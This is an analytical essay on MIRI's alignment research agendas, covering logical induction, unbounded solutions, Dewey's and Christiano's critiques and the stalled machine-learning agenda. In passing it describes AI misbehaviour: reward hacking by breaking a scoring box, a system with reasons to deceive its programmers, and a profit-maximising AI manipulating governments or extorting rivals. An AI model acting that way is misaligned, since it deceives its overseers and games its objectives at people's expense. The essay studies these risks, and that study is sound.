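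The third premise matters most. Soares and Fallenstein wrote that formally understanding a system means knowing exactly what problem it should solve and why this particular system should solve it. Researchers can work on the first part now, but the second requires a design. They admitted that engineers have often built things before anyone had a theory of them. MIRI likewise accepted that neural network researchers could have gone a long way without probability theory, but argued that they would have struggled to say when their methods work or fail, or to find the possibilities that a system rules out from the start and so can never learn. On this premise, people could build advanced AI without the theory, but they would not have good grounds for confidence in the AI.

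### Four criteria, and one that conflicts with the other rule

Soares and Fallenstein chose problems by several criteria besides obscurity. A problem had to be tractable, and it had to be uncrowded, meaning that ordinary AI research was unlikely to solve it anyway. Its solution had to be focused, meaning that it would help people build aligned systems in particular and not just more intelligent ones. Finally, people could not safely hand the problem over to an AI system.

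They illustrated the last criterion with two cases. A capable automated engineer could improve computer vision even if its own vision started out poor. But nobody could safely ask a system with reasons to deceive its programmers to design a way to remove those reasons. People also need to understand a task before they can delegate it. Someone who had never heard of probability theory would struggle to ask a machine to look for good ways of revising its confidence in a claim, or to recognise a good answer.

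Soares and Fallenstein were sure only that their agenda's problems were uncrowded. They expected progress but were less sure of full solutions. They were most defensive about focus, because decision theory and logical uncertainty can sound like general AI theory. They conceded that progress on these topics might make any intelligent system easier to build, but argued that it would make aligned systems markedly easier to build. Wei Dai, who devised one of the decision theories that MIRI drew on, took the worry more seriously and, according to Rice and Manheim, gave it as a reason for stopping work on decision theory. When MIRI restated its criteria in 2015, it kept the other three criteria and left out focus.

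The preference for uncrowded problems, which assumes that an active field can manage without help, conflicts with the applicability rule. For example, Soares and Fallenstein called program verification (proving mathematically that a program meets its specification) absolutely crucial for very reliable software, but left it out because an active community was already studying it. Under the applicability rule, that community would be a reason to include the topic, since its members could start work the next day with methods they already knew.

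Both judgements can be right, because the two agendas had different aims. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* aimed to bring a large profession into safety research. MIRI had seven technical research staff in 2016 and wanted to work where so few people could make a difference, so it avoided problems that universities and companies were well placed to solve. METR's later point that developers already have a commercial reason to remove visible cheating supports MIRI's preference. The drawback of an uncrowded field is that few people can find its mistakes or judge whether its results matter.

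### Chess, diamonds and unlimited computing power

Many problems are uncrowded and badly understood, so MIRI also needed a way to find the important ones. Soares described MIRI's method in a 2015 post, *MIRI's Approach*. The method is to look for what researchers would be unable to solve "even if the challenge were far simpler". One way to simplify a problem is to imagine a computer with no practical limits. If people still can't write the program, they lack an understanding of the task.

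Soares took the main example from chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe wrote an essay arguing that the Mechanical Turk, a machine that appeared to play chess, had to be a fraud. He reasoned that each step in a calculating machine such as Charles Babbage's follows necessarily from the one before, but in chess no move follows necessarily from the position, and the opponent's reply is even less predictable. The Turk did have a person hidden inside, but Poe was wrong to think that no machine could play chess.

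The mathematician Claude Shannon supplied the missing idea, a procedure for playing perfect chess, in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (Shannon, 1950). A program lists every legal move, every reply to each move, and so on until every line of play ends. The resulting tree is enormous but finite, because a game is drawn after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move. The program then marks each final position as a win, loss or draw and works backwards, assuming at every earlier position that the player to move picks the best option. No real computer could finish this procedure.

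The article *unbounded analysis* calls this an unbounded solution, one that works only with unlimited computing power. A practical solution, IBM's Deep Blue, beat the world champion 47 years after Shannon's paper, as Arbital's *Mechanical Turk (example)* points out. But Deep Blue's programmers knew they were approximating the unbounded solution. Someone in Poe's position would not have known where to begin, and would have learned less from Deep Blue's complicated code than from Shannon's outline.

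Soares then applied the test to a machine with a very simple goal. Suppose you have a computer the size of Jupiter, connected to robotic factories, and you want it to make as much diamond as possible. Diamond means carbon atoms each bonded to four others. You don't care what the machine destroys to get the carbon. In 2015 nobody knew how to write a program that would pursue this goal.

The difficulty is clearer when compared with a task that researchers did know how to solve by brute force. Suppose a box shows pictures, asks questions about them and scores the answers. An unlimited computer can treat every possible program as a hypothesis about the box, discard those that conflict with its observations, favour the simpler ones among those that remain, and choose the answers they predict will score highest. It doesn't need to understand how a hypothesis works inside, because only the score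 matters. This works only if the box is indestructible. Otherwise the highest-scoring plan is probably to break it open and set the score to the maximum, which is reward hacking.

A program meant to produce diamonds would have no outside signal that counts them, so it would have to find the carbon atoms in its own model of the world and count their bonds. It would also have to keep the same goal if it discovered that atoms consist of protons, neutrons and electrons and revised its model. Soares concluded that the field lacked a basic concept needed to build such a program, and that faster computers would not supply it.

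Chess may be an unusually favourable example, because practical chess programs also search a tree of moves. Sorting is a less favourable one, because a computer with no limits can sort a list by trying every possible order until it finds the right one, and a programmer learns almost nothing from this about how to sort a million names quickly. An unbounded solution proves that a task makes sense. It can also help with the practical version if the two are similar enough, but nobody can know whether they are before the practical version exists.

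### Why probability theory does not cover unproved statements

MIRI made its best-known advance on logical uncertainty, so the topic is a good test of what this kind of research can achieve. In 2016, mathematicians had quite a bit of evidence for the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, but no proof. A sensible mathematician could have been confident of it without being certain, even though its truth didn't depend on any event in the physical world.

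Ordinary probability theory does not allow uncertainty about a mathematical fact that a reasoner has not yet worked out. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) explains why, using the statement that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. One law of probability holds that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. If the statement about π is true, it follows from the rules of arithmetic, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies it, and a reasoner who obeys the law must be as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2. If the statement is false, the same reasoning requires certainty that it is false. The natural answer of 10% therefore breaks the law in either case, and a reasoner who has not calculated the digit could obey the law only by luck.

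The usual justification for the laws of probability leads to the same problem. Suppose you will buy or sell bets at odds that match your beliefs. If your beliefs violate these laws, a bookmaker can sell you a set of bets, known as a Dutch book, on which you lose money whatever happens. But a bookmaker who has calculated the digit can also take your money, because they know a fact of arithmetic that you don't. To be safe from every bookmaker, you would have to know every logical consequence of your beliefs.

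### A market that nobody can exploit

Garrabrant and colleagues kept the idea of betting but weakened the bookmaker. They treat a reasoner's beliefs as prices in a market. A share in a statement φ is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing otherwise, so a price of 10 cents on day *n*, written P*ₙ*(φ) = 0.1, means the reasoner gives φ a 10% probability that day. Meanwhile, a slow theorem prover adds to a list of proved statements.

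Traders buy and sell at the listed prices. Each trader is a computer program that must compute its strategy for day *n* in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*, such as *n*². At the end of each day, a trader's holdings can be valued in every way consistent with the statements proved so far and the basic rules for "and", "or" and "not". A trader *exploits* the market if these valuations never fall below some fixed loss but have no upper limit. The logical induction criterion is that no such trader exploits the market, and Garrabrant and colleagues call a reasoner that meets it a logical inductor.

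Suppose a market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever, a trader buys one share a day, and the theorem prover proves the statement on day 10. After nine days the trader has spent $4.50 and, as far as anyone has proved, might lose it all. On day 10 the trader owns ten shares that cost $5 and are worth $10. Each later share brings a certain profit of 50 cents, so the trader is $50 ahead by day 100 and keeps gaining forever. The trader has exploited the market while risking no more than $4.50, so a logical inductor cannot keep that price.

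A trader can also profit without knowing which statements are true, or even what they mean. Suppose the theorem prover shows that at least one of φ and ψ is true, but can never settle which. If φ costs 20 cents and ψ costs 30, a trader who buys ten shares of each pays $5 for holdings worth at least $10. Garrabrant and colleagues think this partly explains why the method works, since each trader can correct one small inconsistency without predicting anything else.

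Garrabrant and colleagues prevent a paradox by requiring each trader's orders to change continuously with the price. The paradox involves a statement that its own price today is below 50 cents. If the price is below 50 cents, the statement is true and buyers profit; otherwise, it is false and sellers profit. A trader who could switch abruptly from buying to selling would win at any price. An order that shifts continuously from buying to selling has to pass through zero, so there is always a price at which the trader does nothing.

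### What Garrabrant and colleagues proved

The main theorem of "Logical Induction" is that a computer program can meet the criterion. Each day, the program adds another trader from a list of all efficient traders to a combined fund. It limits how much each trader can lose and gives less weight to traders further down the list. It then looks for prices at which the fund makes almost nothing. If any efficient trader could exploit these prices, the fund could too, so the fund's failure to exploit them means that no efficient trader can.

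Several properties follow from the criterion alone, and most of the proofs describe a trader who would get rich if the property failed:

- Prices settle down. If the price of a statement kept moving between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy low and sell high forever.
- In the limit, the prices obey the laws of probability. Provable statements end at $1 and disprovable ones at zero.
- The price of a statement that nobody can disprove never falls to zero in the limit. If it did, a trader could buy one share for at most 50 cents, another for at most 25, another for at most 12.5 and so on, and own an unlimited number for no more than $1 in total.
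- If the digits of π are as hard to predict as they seem, the inductor learns to give "the *n*th digit is a 7" a probability close to 10% for large *n*.

The inductor can learn patterns before anyone proves them. Suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but nobody can prove this in general. For each input *n*, the statement φ*ₙ* that the output is 0, 1 or 2 is easy to write down and very slow to check. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that P*ₙ*(φ*ₙ*) approaches 1, so from some point on, the inductor gives the *n*th statement a probability near 1 by day *n*, even if the theorem prover needs a million more days to confirm it. They compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy coming to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after checking enough of the earlier ones.

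Logical inductors have accurate beliefs about their own current probabilities and, in most cases, trust their future beliefs more than their present ones. This is relevant to Vingean reflection, the question of how an agent could trust a smarter successor. An agent that relies on formal proof runs into contradictions if it reasons that its own methods are sound and so a successor using similar methods must be too. An agent that uses probabilities can have a limited form of this trust without contradiction.

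Garrabrant and colleagues collected 17 properties that people had wanted from good reasoning about logic. They designed their method only to be computable and hard to exploit, and ten more of the properties followed. This is the best evidence that they found a natural concept instead of fitting a definition to the list. It also somewhat supports the claim that work on a poorly understood problem can change how people see related ones.

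### What it does not give a builder of AI

Garrabrant and colleagues write that logical inductors "are not intended for practical use". The program has to consider an ever-growing collection of traders and search for prices that none of them can exploit, and the researchers call its running time "abysmal".

The deeper limitation, which a faster computer would not remove, is that the theorems describe what happens eventually, and no general method can tell you when. Suppose a program could calculate, for any statement and any price below $1, such as 99 cents, a deadline after which the statement's price would stay above that level if the statement were provable. You could then find out whether any statement is provable by searching for a proof while checking whether the price is too low after any of the deadlines. The search would eventually find a proof of any provable statement, and an unprovable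 statement would eventually miss a deadline because its price settles below $1. Logicians have long known that no program can decide provability, so no program can calculate the deadlines either. An engineer would therefore know that the inductor's beliefs eventually become reliable, but not whether they are reliable yet.

The guarantees also allow long runs of error. Suppose statements come in ever larger blocks, and one unpredictable digit of π determines whether the statements in each block are all true or all false. Giving each statement a probability of 50% is sensible, but the next billion might all be true.

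A logical inductor has no goals and takes no actions. It also has no control over which statements it reasons about, so it cannot direct its computation to the one that matters for an urgent decision. Garrabrant and colleagues left it unclear how well it handles questions about impossible situations, such as what would follow if a known program gave a different output. Decision theory needs answers to those questions in cases like the prisoner's dilemma against a copy. In the shorter version published as *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), they added that the way an inductor updates its beliefs is "not very transparent". This is a weakness because the theory was meant to help people understand how AI systems reason.

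Garrabrant and colleagues hoped that their trading idea would be useful indirectly, as Solomonoff's ideal method of prediction has been. Solomonoff's method is even less practical than theirs, since no computer can run it at all, but its basic approach of consulting many predictors, rewarding accuracy and penalising complexity is now common in statistics and machine learning. Garrabrant and colleagues also hoped that engineers could one day justify a practical system by showing how it approximates an ideal one.

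### Dewey's objection and Soares's reply

Daniel Dewey, who led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety, doubted in 2017 that MIRI's kind of theory would help. He was writing about highly reliable agent design as a whole, including logical uncertainty. He accepted much of MIRI's case, agreeing that existing theories such as AIXI were unsatisfactory, that some design mistakes could be catastrophic, and that people might be unable to intervene once certain systems were running.

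Dewey's main objection was that such a theory would probably not apply to real systems. He knew of no case in which a complete set of axioms for ideal reasoning had helped anyone predict, explain or fix a fault in an AI system. AIXI and Solomonoff's method were the closest precedents, and neither seemed to have been applicable, although two accomplished machine learning researchers had told him that AIXI inspired them. Approximations to the theory might take too much computation to run, or might lose the properties that made it attractive. Even if someone could describe a neural network as an approximation to Solomonoff's method, that might not help anyone understand how the network works or how it might fail.

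Dewey attached numbers to these doubts, and the three that people might easily confuse refer to different things:

| Dewey's credence | In what | What it takes into account |
|---|---|---|
| 25%, with a question mark | The theory will apply to advanced AI systems | The technical doubts above |
| About 20% | A mature theory would significantly help researchers build aligned systems around the time advanced AI first becomes possible, if they did relatively little other alignment research | The technical doubts, and the small number of AI researchers who supported the work |
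| About 10% | A mature theory would significantly help, given the other alignment research that people could do | All of the above, and the promise of other approaches |

Dewey thought the 10% figure, rather than the 20%, should guide decisions. Both figures assume that the theory is highly mature, so they leave out the risk that researchers never finish it. The difference between them comes from Dewey's hopes for another approach, which trains AI systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of. If that approach worked, MIRI's theory would add little.

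Soares replied that AIXI was a poor test. It had little influence because it combined ideas the field already used, such as searching a tree of possible actions and penalising complicated hypotheses. The work of Shannon, Alan Turing and Thomas Bayes offered better comparisons. Hardly anyone builds a perfect Bayesian reasoner, but machine learning researchers often use Bayesian arguments to justify their methods. Soares expected a good theory of logical uncertainty to be useful in a similar way.

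He also corrected the impression that MIRI expected any small bug to cause a disaster. He thought the most likely result of a serious design flaw was a system that did not work. The next most likely was a system that its developers could see was misaligned but could not work out how to fix in a reasonable time. He compared the mistakes that worried him to an early decision about how the C programming language marks the end of a piece of text, which seemed minor in the 1970s but was still causing security holes decades later.

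When Dewey asked which failures a given piece of theory would prevent, Soares answered that there was usually no simple match between a research problem and a failure. In a passage that Rice and Manheim quote, he wrote that MIRI expected the work to help "in a gestalt way with many different known failure modes", including deception and unstable goals. This position is coherent, since probability theory did not arise to fix one particular fault either. But it makes the claim very hard to test, because a predicted general improvement in understanding may take decades to confirm or rule out, whereas researchers can learn within a month that a specific method doesn't stop a specific failure.

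Dewey was not sure how much he and MIRI disagreed about applicability. They may have disagreed more about the alternatives, since he understood MIRI to think that other research was very unlikely to make up for a lack of progress on theory. MIRI also had a different idea of how the theory would be used. Soares had written in 2016 that most of MIRI's work aimed to give the field ideas for new AI techniques that were more principled than the machine learning of the time. He therefore hoped to influence which kind of advanced AI people built first, not only to explain whatever they built.

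That hope has not come true. The leading systems of 2026 are trained neural networks, the case where Dewey thought the theory was least likely to apply. Developers also seem to have reduced cheating through trial and error, without a theory of ideal reasoning. The evidence so far favours Dewey on whether the theory applies. But it does not refute MIRI's claim about justified confidence, because trial and error has not shown developers how far they can trust a low cheating rate on a benchmark.

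### Four different arguments for the same research

Part of the difficulty in settling this dispute is that people have defended the research for different reasons. Rice and Manheim separated four arguments and matched them with the objections that critics had raised:

| Argument | What the research would provide | Who has made the argument | An objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidental utility | Some useful knowledge, for example about how flawed decision procedures could fail | Wei Dai | It might speed up AI more than it helps alignment |
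| Deconfusion | Clearer concepts of agency and reasoning, even without a finished theory | Several people at MIRI, including Soares and Yudkowsky | Other research also reduces confusion, and vague concepts may not help engineers |
| Precise specification | A theory exact enough to build at least one advanced agent that people understand | Abram Demski of MIRI, who thought it possible | Good reasoning may be too messy for such a theory, or the theory may be unusable in practice |
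| Prediction | A theory exact enough to predict roughly what any agent will do, however people built it | John Wentworth | The same objections, against a harder goal |

Of the four arguments, only incidental utility leaves open whether other research might be more important. Anyone who uses one of the other three makes the much stronger claim that alignment is hopeless without this work.

Precise specification and prediction are easy to confuse. Precise specification requires researchers to understand one kind of advanced system, which they can design for the purpose, while prediction requires them to understand whatever systems other people build, including neural networks whose inner workings nobody can follow. Rice and Manheim found no MIRI researcher who had argued for prediction, although some critics seemed to assume that this was MIRI's aim. Rice and Manheim thought Dewey's objection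 could apply to either argument.

Critics of precise specification have different objections. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, expected MIRI's theories to remain too imprecise for anyone to build several more layers of reasoning on them, an objection that a new theorem could answer. Dewey thought that even a precise theory might be of no use to engineers, and only a working application could answer that concern.

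Logical induction is the clearest support for the deconfusion argument. Before 2016, researchers wanted many properties from a method of reasoning about unproved statements, but did not know which of them were compatible. Logical induction gave them one definition that satisfied twelve of these properties, and a proof that a program could meet that definition. It helps much less with precise specification, because the program is too slow for anyone to build a working agent around it. So far, it also offers almost no help in predicting what a trained neural network will do next.

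## Why MIRI's machine-learning agenda made little progress

Logical induction succeeded on a problem that has little to do with neural networks. In the same year, MIRI began work on eight problems closely tied to neural networks and made hardly any headway. The contrast helps distinguish three properties of a research problem. A problem is important if solving it would considerably reduce the danger from advanced AI. It is relevant to machine learning if it arises in systems that learn from data. It is tractable if researchers can make real progress with the knowledge and tools they already have. A problem can have any of these properties without the others. For example, defending an image classifier against tiny changes to a picture is relevant and fairly tractable, but perhaps not very important. MIRI considered its eight problems important and relevant, and hoped they would also be tractable.

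### What the agenda assumed

Jessica Taylor, who led the work, explained its assumptions in a 2016 talk, published as MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*. The goal was to learn how to train a smarter-than-human system to carry out large, useful tasks. The agenda assumed that:

- advanced AI may be a more powerful version of current machine learning, still relying on something like deep learning;
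- artificial general intelligence may arrive within about 20 years;
- people should build AI that carries out bounded tasks, and researchers can already study how to do so.

Taylor was not confident that all of this was true, but thought it deserved about as much attention as the most likely alternatives. She also argued that even if advanced AI mostly differed from machine learning, the parts that resembled machine learning would be the easiest to study early. She thought the scenarios in which advanced AI came soon would be the most urgent, even if it was a long way off.

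Bounded tasks include "cure cancer" and "build a million houses", but not "learn human values and do whatever people would approve of after enough reflection". People would help clarify the task and check the plans, while the system did most of the intellectual work. Taylor hoped such systems would be enough to prevent a global catastrophe, and that people could then develop more ambitious ones under less time pressure.

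Taylor and colleagues set a high standard for solutions. A method had to keep working in systems far more capable than any that existed, so it could not rely on the system failing to discover some fact or strategy. They had in mind guarantees such as a system making no significant mistakes after a certain period. Even so, they wrote that their topics "appear tractable today".

### Forecasts and results

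Taylor, Patrick LaVictoire and Andrew Critch, who made up half of MIRI's team, planned to spend most of their time on the agenda for at least a year. They hoped to learn, among other things, whether early safety work on advanced learning systems was tractable at all. In an August update (MIRI, 2016), Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, said he expected modest progress in error tolerance and value specification, the two areas that covered most of the agenda, but that breakthroughs were hard to predict in such a new programme.

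Soares rated progress on a scale where 1 means limited, 3 modest and 5 sizable. The scores below come from MIRI's *2016 in review* (2017) and *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017).

| Area | Progress in 2015 | Forecast for 2016 | Progress in 2016 | Forecast for 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical uncertainty and embedded world-models | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Decision theory | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Vingean reflection | 3 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
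| Error tolerance | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Value specification | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

These are MIRI's judgements of its own work. They reflect the largest result in each area rather than the number of results. The 2017 forecasts cover only research that MIRI expected to make public.

MIRI attributed the shortfall in the last two rows partly to the work being at an early stage, and partly to the time its staff had spent writing up results and proposals. Soares called that writing one of MIRI's main mistakes of 2016. But it took time from all of MIRI's research, so it does little to explain why work on logical uncertainty went so much better.

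By April 2017, MIRI's senior staff had come to expect artificial general intelligence sooner, which made them think it more likely to share features with current machine learning. The agenda was meant to prepare for that scenario, so it now seemed more relevant. But it also seemed less tractable, and Soares forecast only limited progress in its two main areas.

MIRI cut back work on the machine-learning agenda in 2017. Its *2017 in review* (2018) still called the agenda's problems "highly important", but "less obviously tractable" than those on its other agendas. By December 2017, according to *MIRI 2017 fundraiser and strategy update* (2017), MIRI had moved most of them into a branch of agent foundations called robust delegation, which studies how to hand a task to another agent with good reason to trust it.

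### A simple version with a solution

One of the eight problems was how a system can detect that its training data leave a question open. "Knows What It Knows" learning had already solved this in simple cases. In this method, the program keeps every model that has fitted the data well so far. Each model gives a probability, for instance that a picture shows a cat. If the models' probabilities for a new case differ by more than a fixed margin ε, the program outputs "I don't know" and asks a person. Otherwise it gives an answer within ε of all the models, which is also within ε of the truth as long as the correct model is still in the set. The person's replies gradually eliminate the wrong models, which limits how often the program has to ask.

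However, the method is efficient only for simple kinds of model, and one of the models has to be correct. Taylor pointed out that the second condition is unrealistic, because no model small enough to fit inside a machine can describe the whole universe. She tried replacing it with a weaker condition, known as a grain of truth:

Q(*f*) ≥ P(*f*) / *k*, for every rule *f*

Here *f* is a possible rule for labelling cases, Q(*f*) is the probability the system initially gives that rule, and P(*f*) is the probability it should have given. If *k* is 100, a rule that should have been given a probability of 50% must get at least 0.5%. The system's initial beliefs can therefore be badly wrong, as long as they do not almost exclude the correct rule.

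Early results suggested that, in at least some settings, a system could perform well under this condition and avoid catastrophic errors. Taylor developed her ideas on the problem further with Ryan Carey, an assistant researcher. By 2017 she thought they had probably reached a dead end, though she was not very sure.

### Taylor's explanation

Taylor gave a personal account of the agenda in 2017, after she had stopped working on it. She thought it had stalled mainly because the problems were very hard, which she connected to how the group had chosen them. They had picked problems that seemed important and plausibly solvable. To argue that a problem was plausibly solvable, they usually started with a flawed method, such as using a reward signal to teach a system a goal in the outside world, and then gave a vague reason to think that something better was possible, such as that people do it differently.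 A researcher could take some hope from this that a solution existed, but would learn very little about where to look for it.

Taylor thought researchers on logical uncertainty had started from a much stronger intuition. Even before logical induction, someone could reasonably have felt sure that a method that becomes reliable only in the long run would solve many of the problems. She concluded that such strong intuitions are a better guide to what to work on because, even when they are wrong, they rest on a definite picture that research can test.

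The agenda also lacked a clear test for a solution. Researchers on logical uncertainty could list the properties they wanted and check whether a proposed definition had them. But Taylor was not sure that anyone could write down a recognisable mathematical statement of the problem of giving a system goals about the world rather than about its sensor readings. She preferred theory to experiment, but found that theory alone did not get far with such questions.

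Finally, the agenda took on the whole difficulty of alignment at once. A researcher can study logical uncertainty without deciding what goals an AI system should have. Taylor and colleagues, by contrast, wanted to be able to ask an AI system to find a cure for Parkinson's disease "without doing anything drastic". They would accept a plan to rent computers and search for remedies, but not one that damaged the biosphere by building huge numbers of robotic laboratories. To make that request precise, researchers must specify the goal, decide which side effects matter, and make sure the system does not exploit gaps in either definition.

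Taylor came to believe that several of these problems were philosophically as well as mathematically hard, because existing ideas about them were confused and simply putting those ideas into mathematics would fail. Her experience with machine learning led her back to an argument for agent foundations, that researchers first need clearer concepts.

### How far one account can go

MIRI agreed with Taylor that the agenda had been less tractable than its other work, and she had no obvious motive to belittle a programme she had led. But both judgements came from the same small organisation, and the slow progress could have several other explanations.

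The agenda got less effort than MIRI had announced. Taylor, who was officially in charge, wrote that she had mostly worked on other things, including logical induction and why Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed. She thought this had been a better use of her time. Other work probably appealed to her partly because the agenda's problems were hard, so the lack of progress may have partly caused the lack of effort. Still, the agenda never got enough sustained attention for its failure to be strong evidence.

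The subject matter may also have been harder, regardless of how the problems were chosen. Error tolerance scored 1 in 2015, before the machine-learning agenda existed. Work on what an AI system should want, and on whether people can correct it, was already progressing slowly under the 2014 agenda. Neither the focus on machine learning nor the weak intuitions of 2016 can explain that earlier slow progress.

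Hindsight may also affect the comparison, because it is easy to remember a problem as having felt solvable once someone has solved it. Vingean reflection is a useful check, since MIRI recorded its expectations in advance. MIRI had planned to give the topic less attention in 2016 because it thought further progress needed other tools, and Soares forecast a score of 1. Logical induction then unexpectedly solved several of the outstanding problems, and the score was 4. Taylor could reply that researchers had always felt sure that an agent could trust its own reasoning. If so, they were right that a solution existed, but their intuition did not help them predict when they would find it or which topic it would come from.

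*MIRI 2020 updates and strategy*, by Soares, reported that the research directions MIRI began in 2017 had also "largely failed", which is another reason for caution about Taylor's view. Ambitious research often fails, so one stalled programme cannot show that the way its problems were chosen was to blame. To test Taylor's view properly, someone would have to record how solvable many problems seemed before work began and compare those judgments with the results years later.

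Tractability also depends on the method and on the standard a solution has to meet. MIRI's theorists struggled even to state the problem of giving an AI goals about the outside world. Researchers have since measured how often models engage in reward hacking, a closely related problem, and some developers have greatly reduced it. Reducing failures is progress, but it falls well short of the guarantees that Taylor and her colleagues wanted.

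The evidence supports the modest lesson that anyone who proposes a problem needs a separate reason to think it tractable, such as a partial result to build on or a way to recognise progress. Soares and Fallenstein gave such a reason in 2014, when they chose agent design as the challenge with the most "currently tractable" questions.

### Choosing research that outsiders understand

MIRI had chosen its machine-learning problems partly because it expected them to lead to collaborations more easily than its work on logical uncertainty. One of its several stated reasons for the agenda was the chance to draw machine learning researchers into alignment. Amodei and his colleagues had made the same recruitment argument for their concrete problems.

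Taylor had considered being understandable to people outside alignment research a significant advantage, though not one of the main ones. By 2017 she had changed her mind. She argued that outsiders are worse at telling good work in the field from bad, so a researcher who has to satisfy them will feel pressure to do worse work, and that people may come to confuse what impresses outsiders with what is good. She still thought being understandable was slightly beneficial overall, since it could bring in people, money and prestige. But she no longer intended to give it much weight when choosing what to work on, and preferred to do the research first and explain it afterwards.

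This is good advice for one researcher who already has a promising idea, but it is less convincing for a whole field. Outsiders may overlook good work, but they can also notice when a small group has become too easily satisfied with its own results. Explaining the research afterwards also takes effort, as MIRI found in 2016, and is harder if the researcher chose the problem without considering who might understand it.

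The agenda's failure does not refute the recruitment argument, because recruitment depends on problems being tractable as well as familiar. Amodei wanted problems on which a newcomer could write a paper. Taylor's problems were easy to illustrate with robots making sandwiches, so outsiders could understand them, but a newcomer who tried to solve one would have met the same obstacles as MIRI. Taylor still recommended the agenda to people new to AI safety as a list of problems to think about, and encouraged machine learning researchers to read it alongside other agendas while forming their own view of the whole problem.

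### Three claims about machine learning

People sometimes described MIRI's agenda as a bet on aligning AI built with existing methods. Rob Bensinger, who managed MIRI's research communications, later objected that this confused three claims:

- **Descent:** advanced AI may come from techniques that descend from current machine learning.
- **Usefulness:** studying machine learning can help researchers understand alignment.
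- **Sufficiency:** people can align advanced AI built without deep new insights into intelligence.

According to Bensinger, the agenda relied on some combination of descent and usefulness, but not on sufficiency. He thought MIRI's researchers would still need deep new insights to align the resulting systems. Someone who accepted descent but rejected sufficiency could conclude that the world was heading for machines nobody could control. It was also possible to accept usefulness while expecting the first advanced AI to work quite differently, as Taylor's fallback argument allowed.

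MIRI's machine-learning agenda prepared for a scenario that MIRI hoped to avoid. One reply in the discussion of *MIRI update and fundraising case*, Soares's 2016 post for donors, describes the agenda's premise as a "relatively pessimistic scenario", in which little time is left and AI is hardly more principled than the deep learning of the day. The reply's writer was still somewhat optimistic that some such scenarios could end well.

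The neural networks of 2026 strongly support descent, and the experiments on reward hacking support usefulness. Neither establishes sufficiency.

### Christiano's case for prosaic AI

Paul Christiano argued in November 2016 that researchers should take seriously the possibility that known methods are enough to build AI that can match human behaviour, and should start with that case. He called such AI "prosaic". Its builders would use methods such as reinforcement learning, with more computing power and many improvements in detail, without anyone discovering anything fundamentally new about how intelligence works. Prosaic AI alignment is the problem of getting such a system to do what people want.

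He worried that reinforcement learning works best with a reward that is easy to calculate. A company run entirely by an AI system trained to maximise profit might make cheaper goods, but it might also manipulate governments or extort its rivals. The owners and the public could still benefit as long as they could control it. As such companies grew more powerful than their owners and the police, profit would no longer be a good substitute for what people wanted. Everyone could agree to use only weakened systems, but anyone who broke the agreement would gain an advantage.

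Christiano put the chance of prosaic AI above 10%, which he thought justified making it the largest focus of alignment research. Even if advanced AI needed new ideas, it would probably still use many of the same techniques and share some of the same problems. He also thought alignment research mattered most if powerful AI came soon, and that AI was more likely to be prosaic in that case.

He expected little benefit from waiting to see the finished systems, and gave a bound on how much researchers could gain by it. If the most likely design has a 25% chance of being built, work on it today has a one in four chance of being useful. Knowing which design will be built would therefore make the work at most four times as valuable on average, even if nothing learned about one design applied to another. In general, the gain is at most a factor of 1/*p*, where *p* is the probability of the most likely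 design.

This argument shows that a problem may be nearly as easy to work on now as it will be later, but the problem could still be extremely hard at both times. Christiano acknowledged that no existing alignment proposal was ready to turn into code, and that researchers would need good ideas before they knew which experiments to run. MIRI's machine-learning agenda had run into much the same difficulty.

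MIRI's main objection was that prosaic AI probably cannot be aligned. On this view, people need to understand intelligence much more deeply before they build advanced AI, and research that assumes they won't gain that understanding is likely to be wasted. Christiano replied that nobody could be confident of this, because showing that a problem has no solution requires ruling out every possible approach, and no argument he knew of came close. He added that the research would be valuable even if MIRI was right, because it could produce strong evidence that prosaic AI cannot be aligned. People would then know that they could not catch up on safety after building it, and the evidence might persuade developers to change course or coordinate.

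The reply about confidence is persuasive, since MIRI had an expectation rather than a proof. The reply about the value of failure is weaker, because it assumes that failed research will reveal a clear obstacle. Wei Dai doubted this. He thought that safe and efficient AI designs almost certainly exist, so researchers were unlikely to find a fundamental reason why nobody could build one. He suggested that aligned AI might just take much more time and money than unaligned AI, for many untidy reasons. MIRI's researchers found no clear obstacle either. They came away with a vaguer understanding and a suspicion that their concepts were confused, which persuaded them to move on but didn't let them tell anyone else that the problems had no solution.

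## Making AI systems safer by reducing their autonomy

Wei Dai's suggestion that aligned AI might cost more than unaligned AI applies most clearly to methods that make a system safer by letting it do less on its own. In its July 2016 announcement, MIRI grouped three of the machine-learning agenda's problems under the heading "increasing safety by reducing autonomy". It reserved the other five for systems that pursue goals by themselves, because it expected situations in which nobody could supervise them.

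MIRI's announcement joins autonomy and capability with a slash when it describes what designers could trade for safety, but the two are different, though easy to confuse. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define autonomy as the extent to which developers have designed an agent to act without its user's involvement. By this definition, a very able system has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, and a program that can only do arithmetic has a good deal if it runs unsupervised all day.

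Feng and colleagues describe how one agent could work at five levels of autonomy when a user asks for help understanding how generative AI has affected the US economy. At the lowest level, the user plans the work, and the agent suggests search terms or summarises a page on request. At the middle level, the agent plans and carries out the work but stops to ask which topics to explore further. At the highest, the user only observes. The model, its tools and the computer it works on are the same at every level, so the developer can choose how much autonomy the agent has.

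### Act-based agents

The three autonomy-reducing problems concern what MIRI calls act-based agents. These are hypothetical systems that act on their users' short-term instrumental preferences, meaning what users want done next as a step towards something else. A scientist might ask such an agent to find a paper, check a calculation and draft a letter. An agent with the goal of curing a disease would instead choose its own steps, perhaps over years. Designers of act-based agents don't have to specify what people ultimately value, which nobody knows how to do. Users' short-term preferences also usually include knowing what the agent is doing and being able to stop it.

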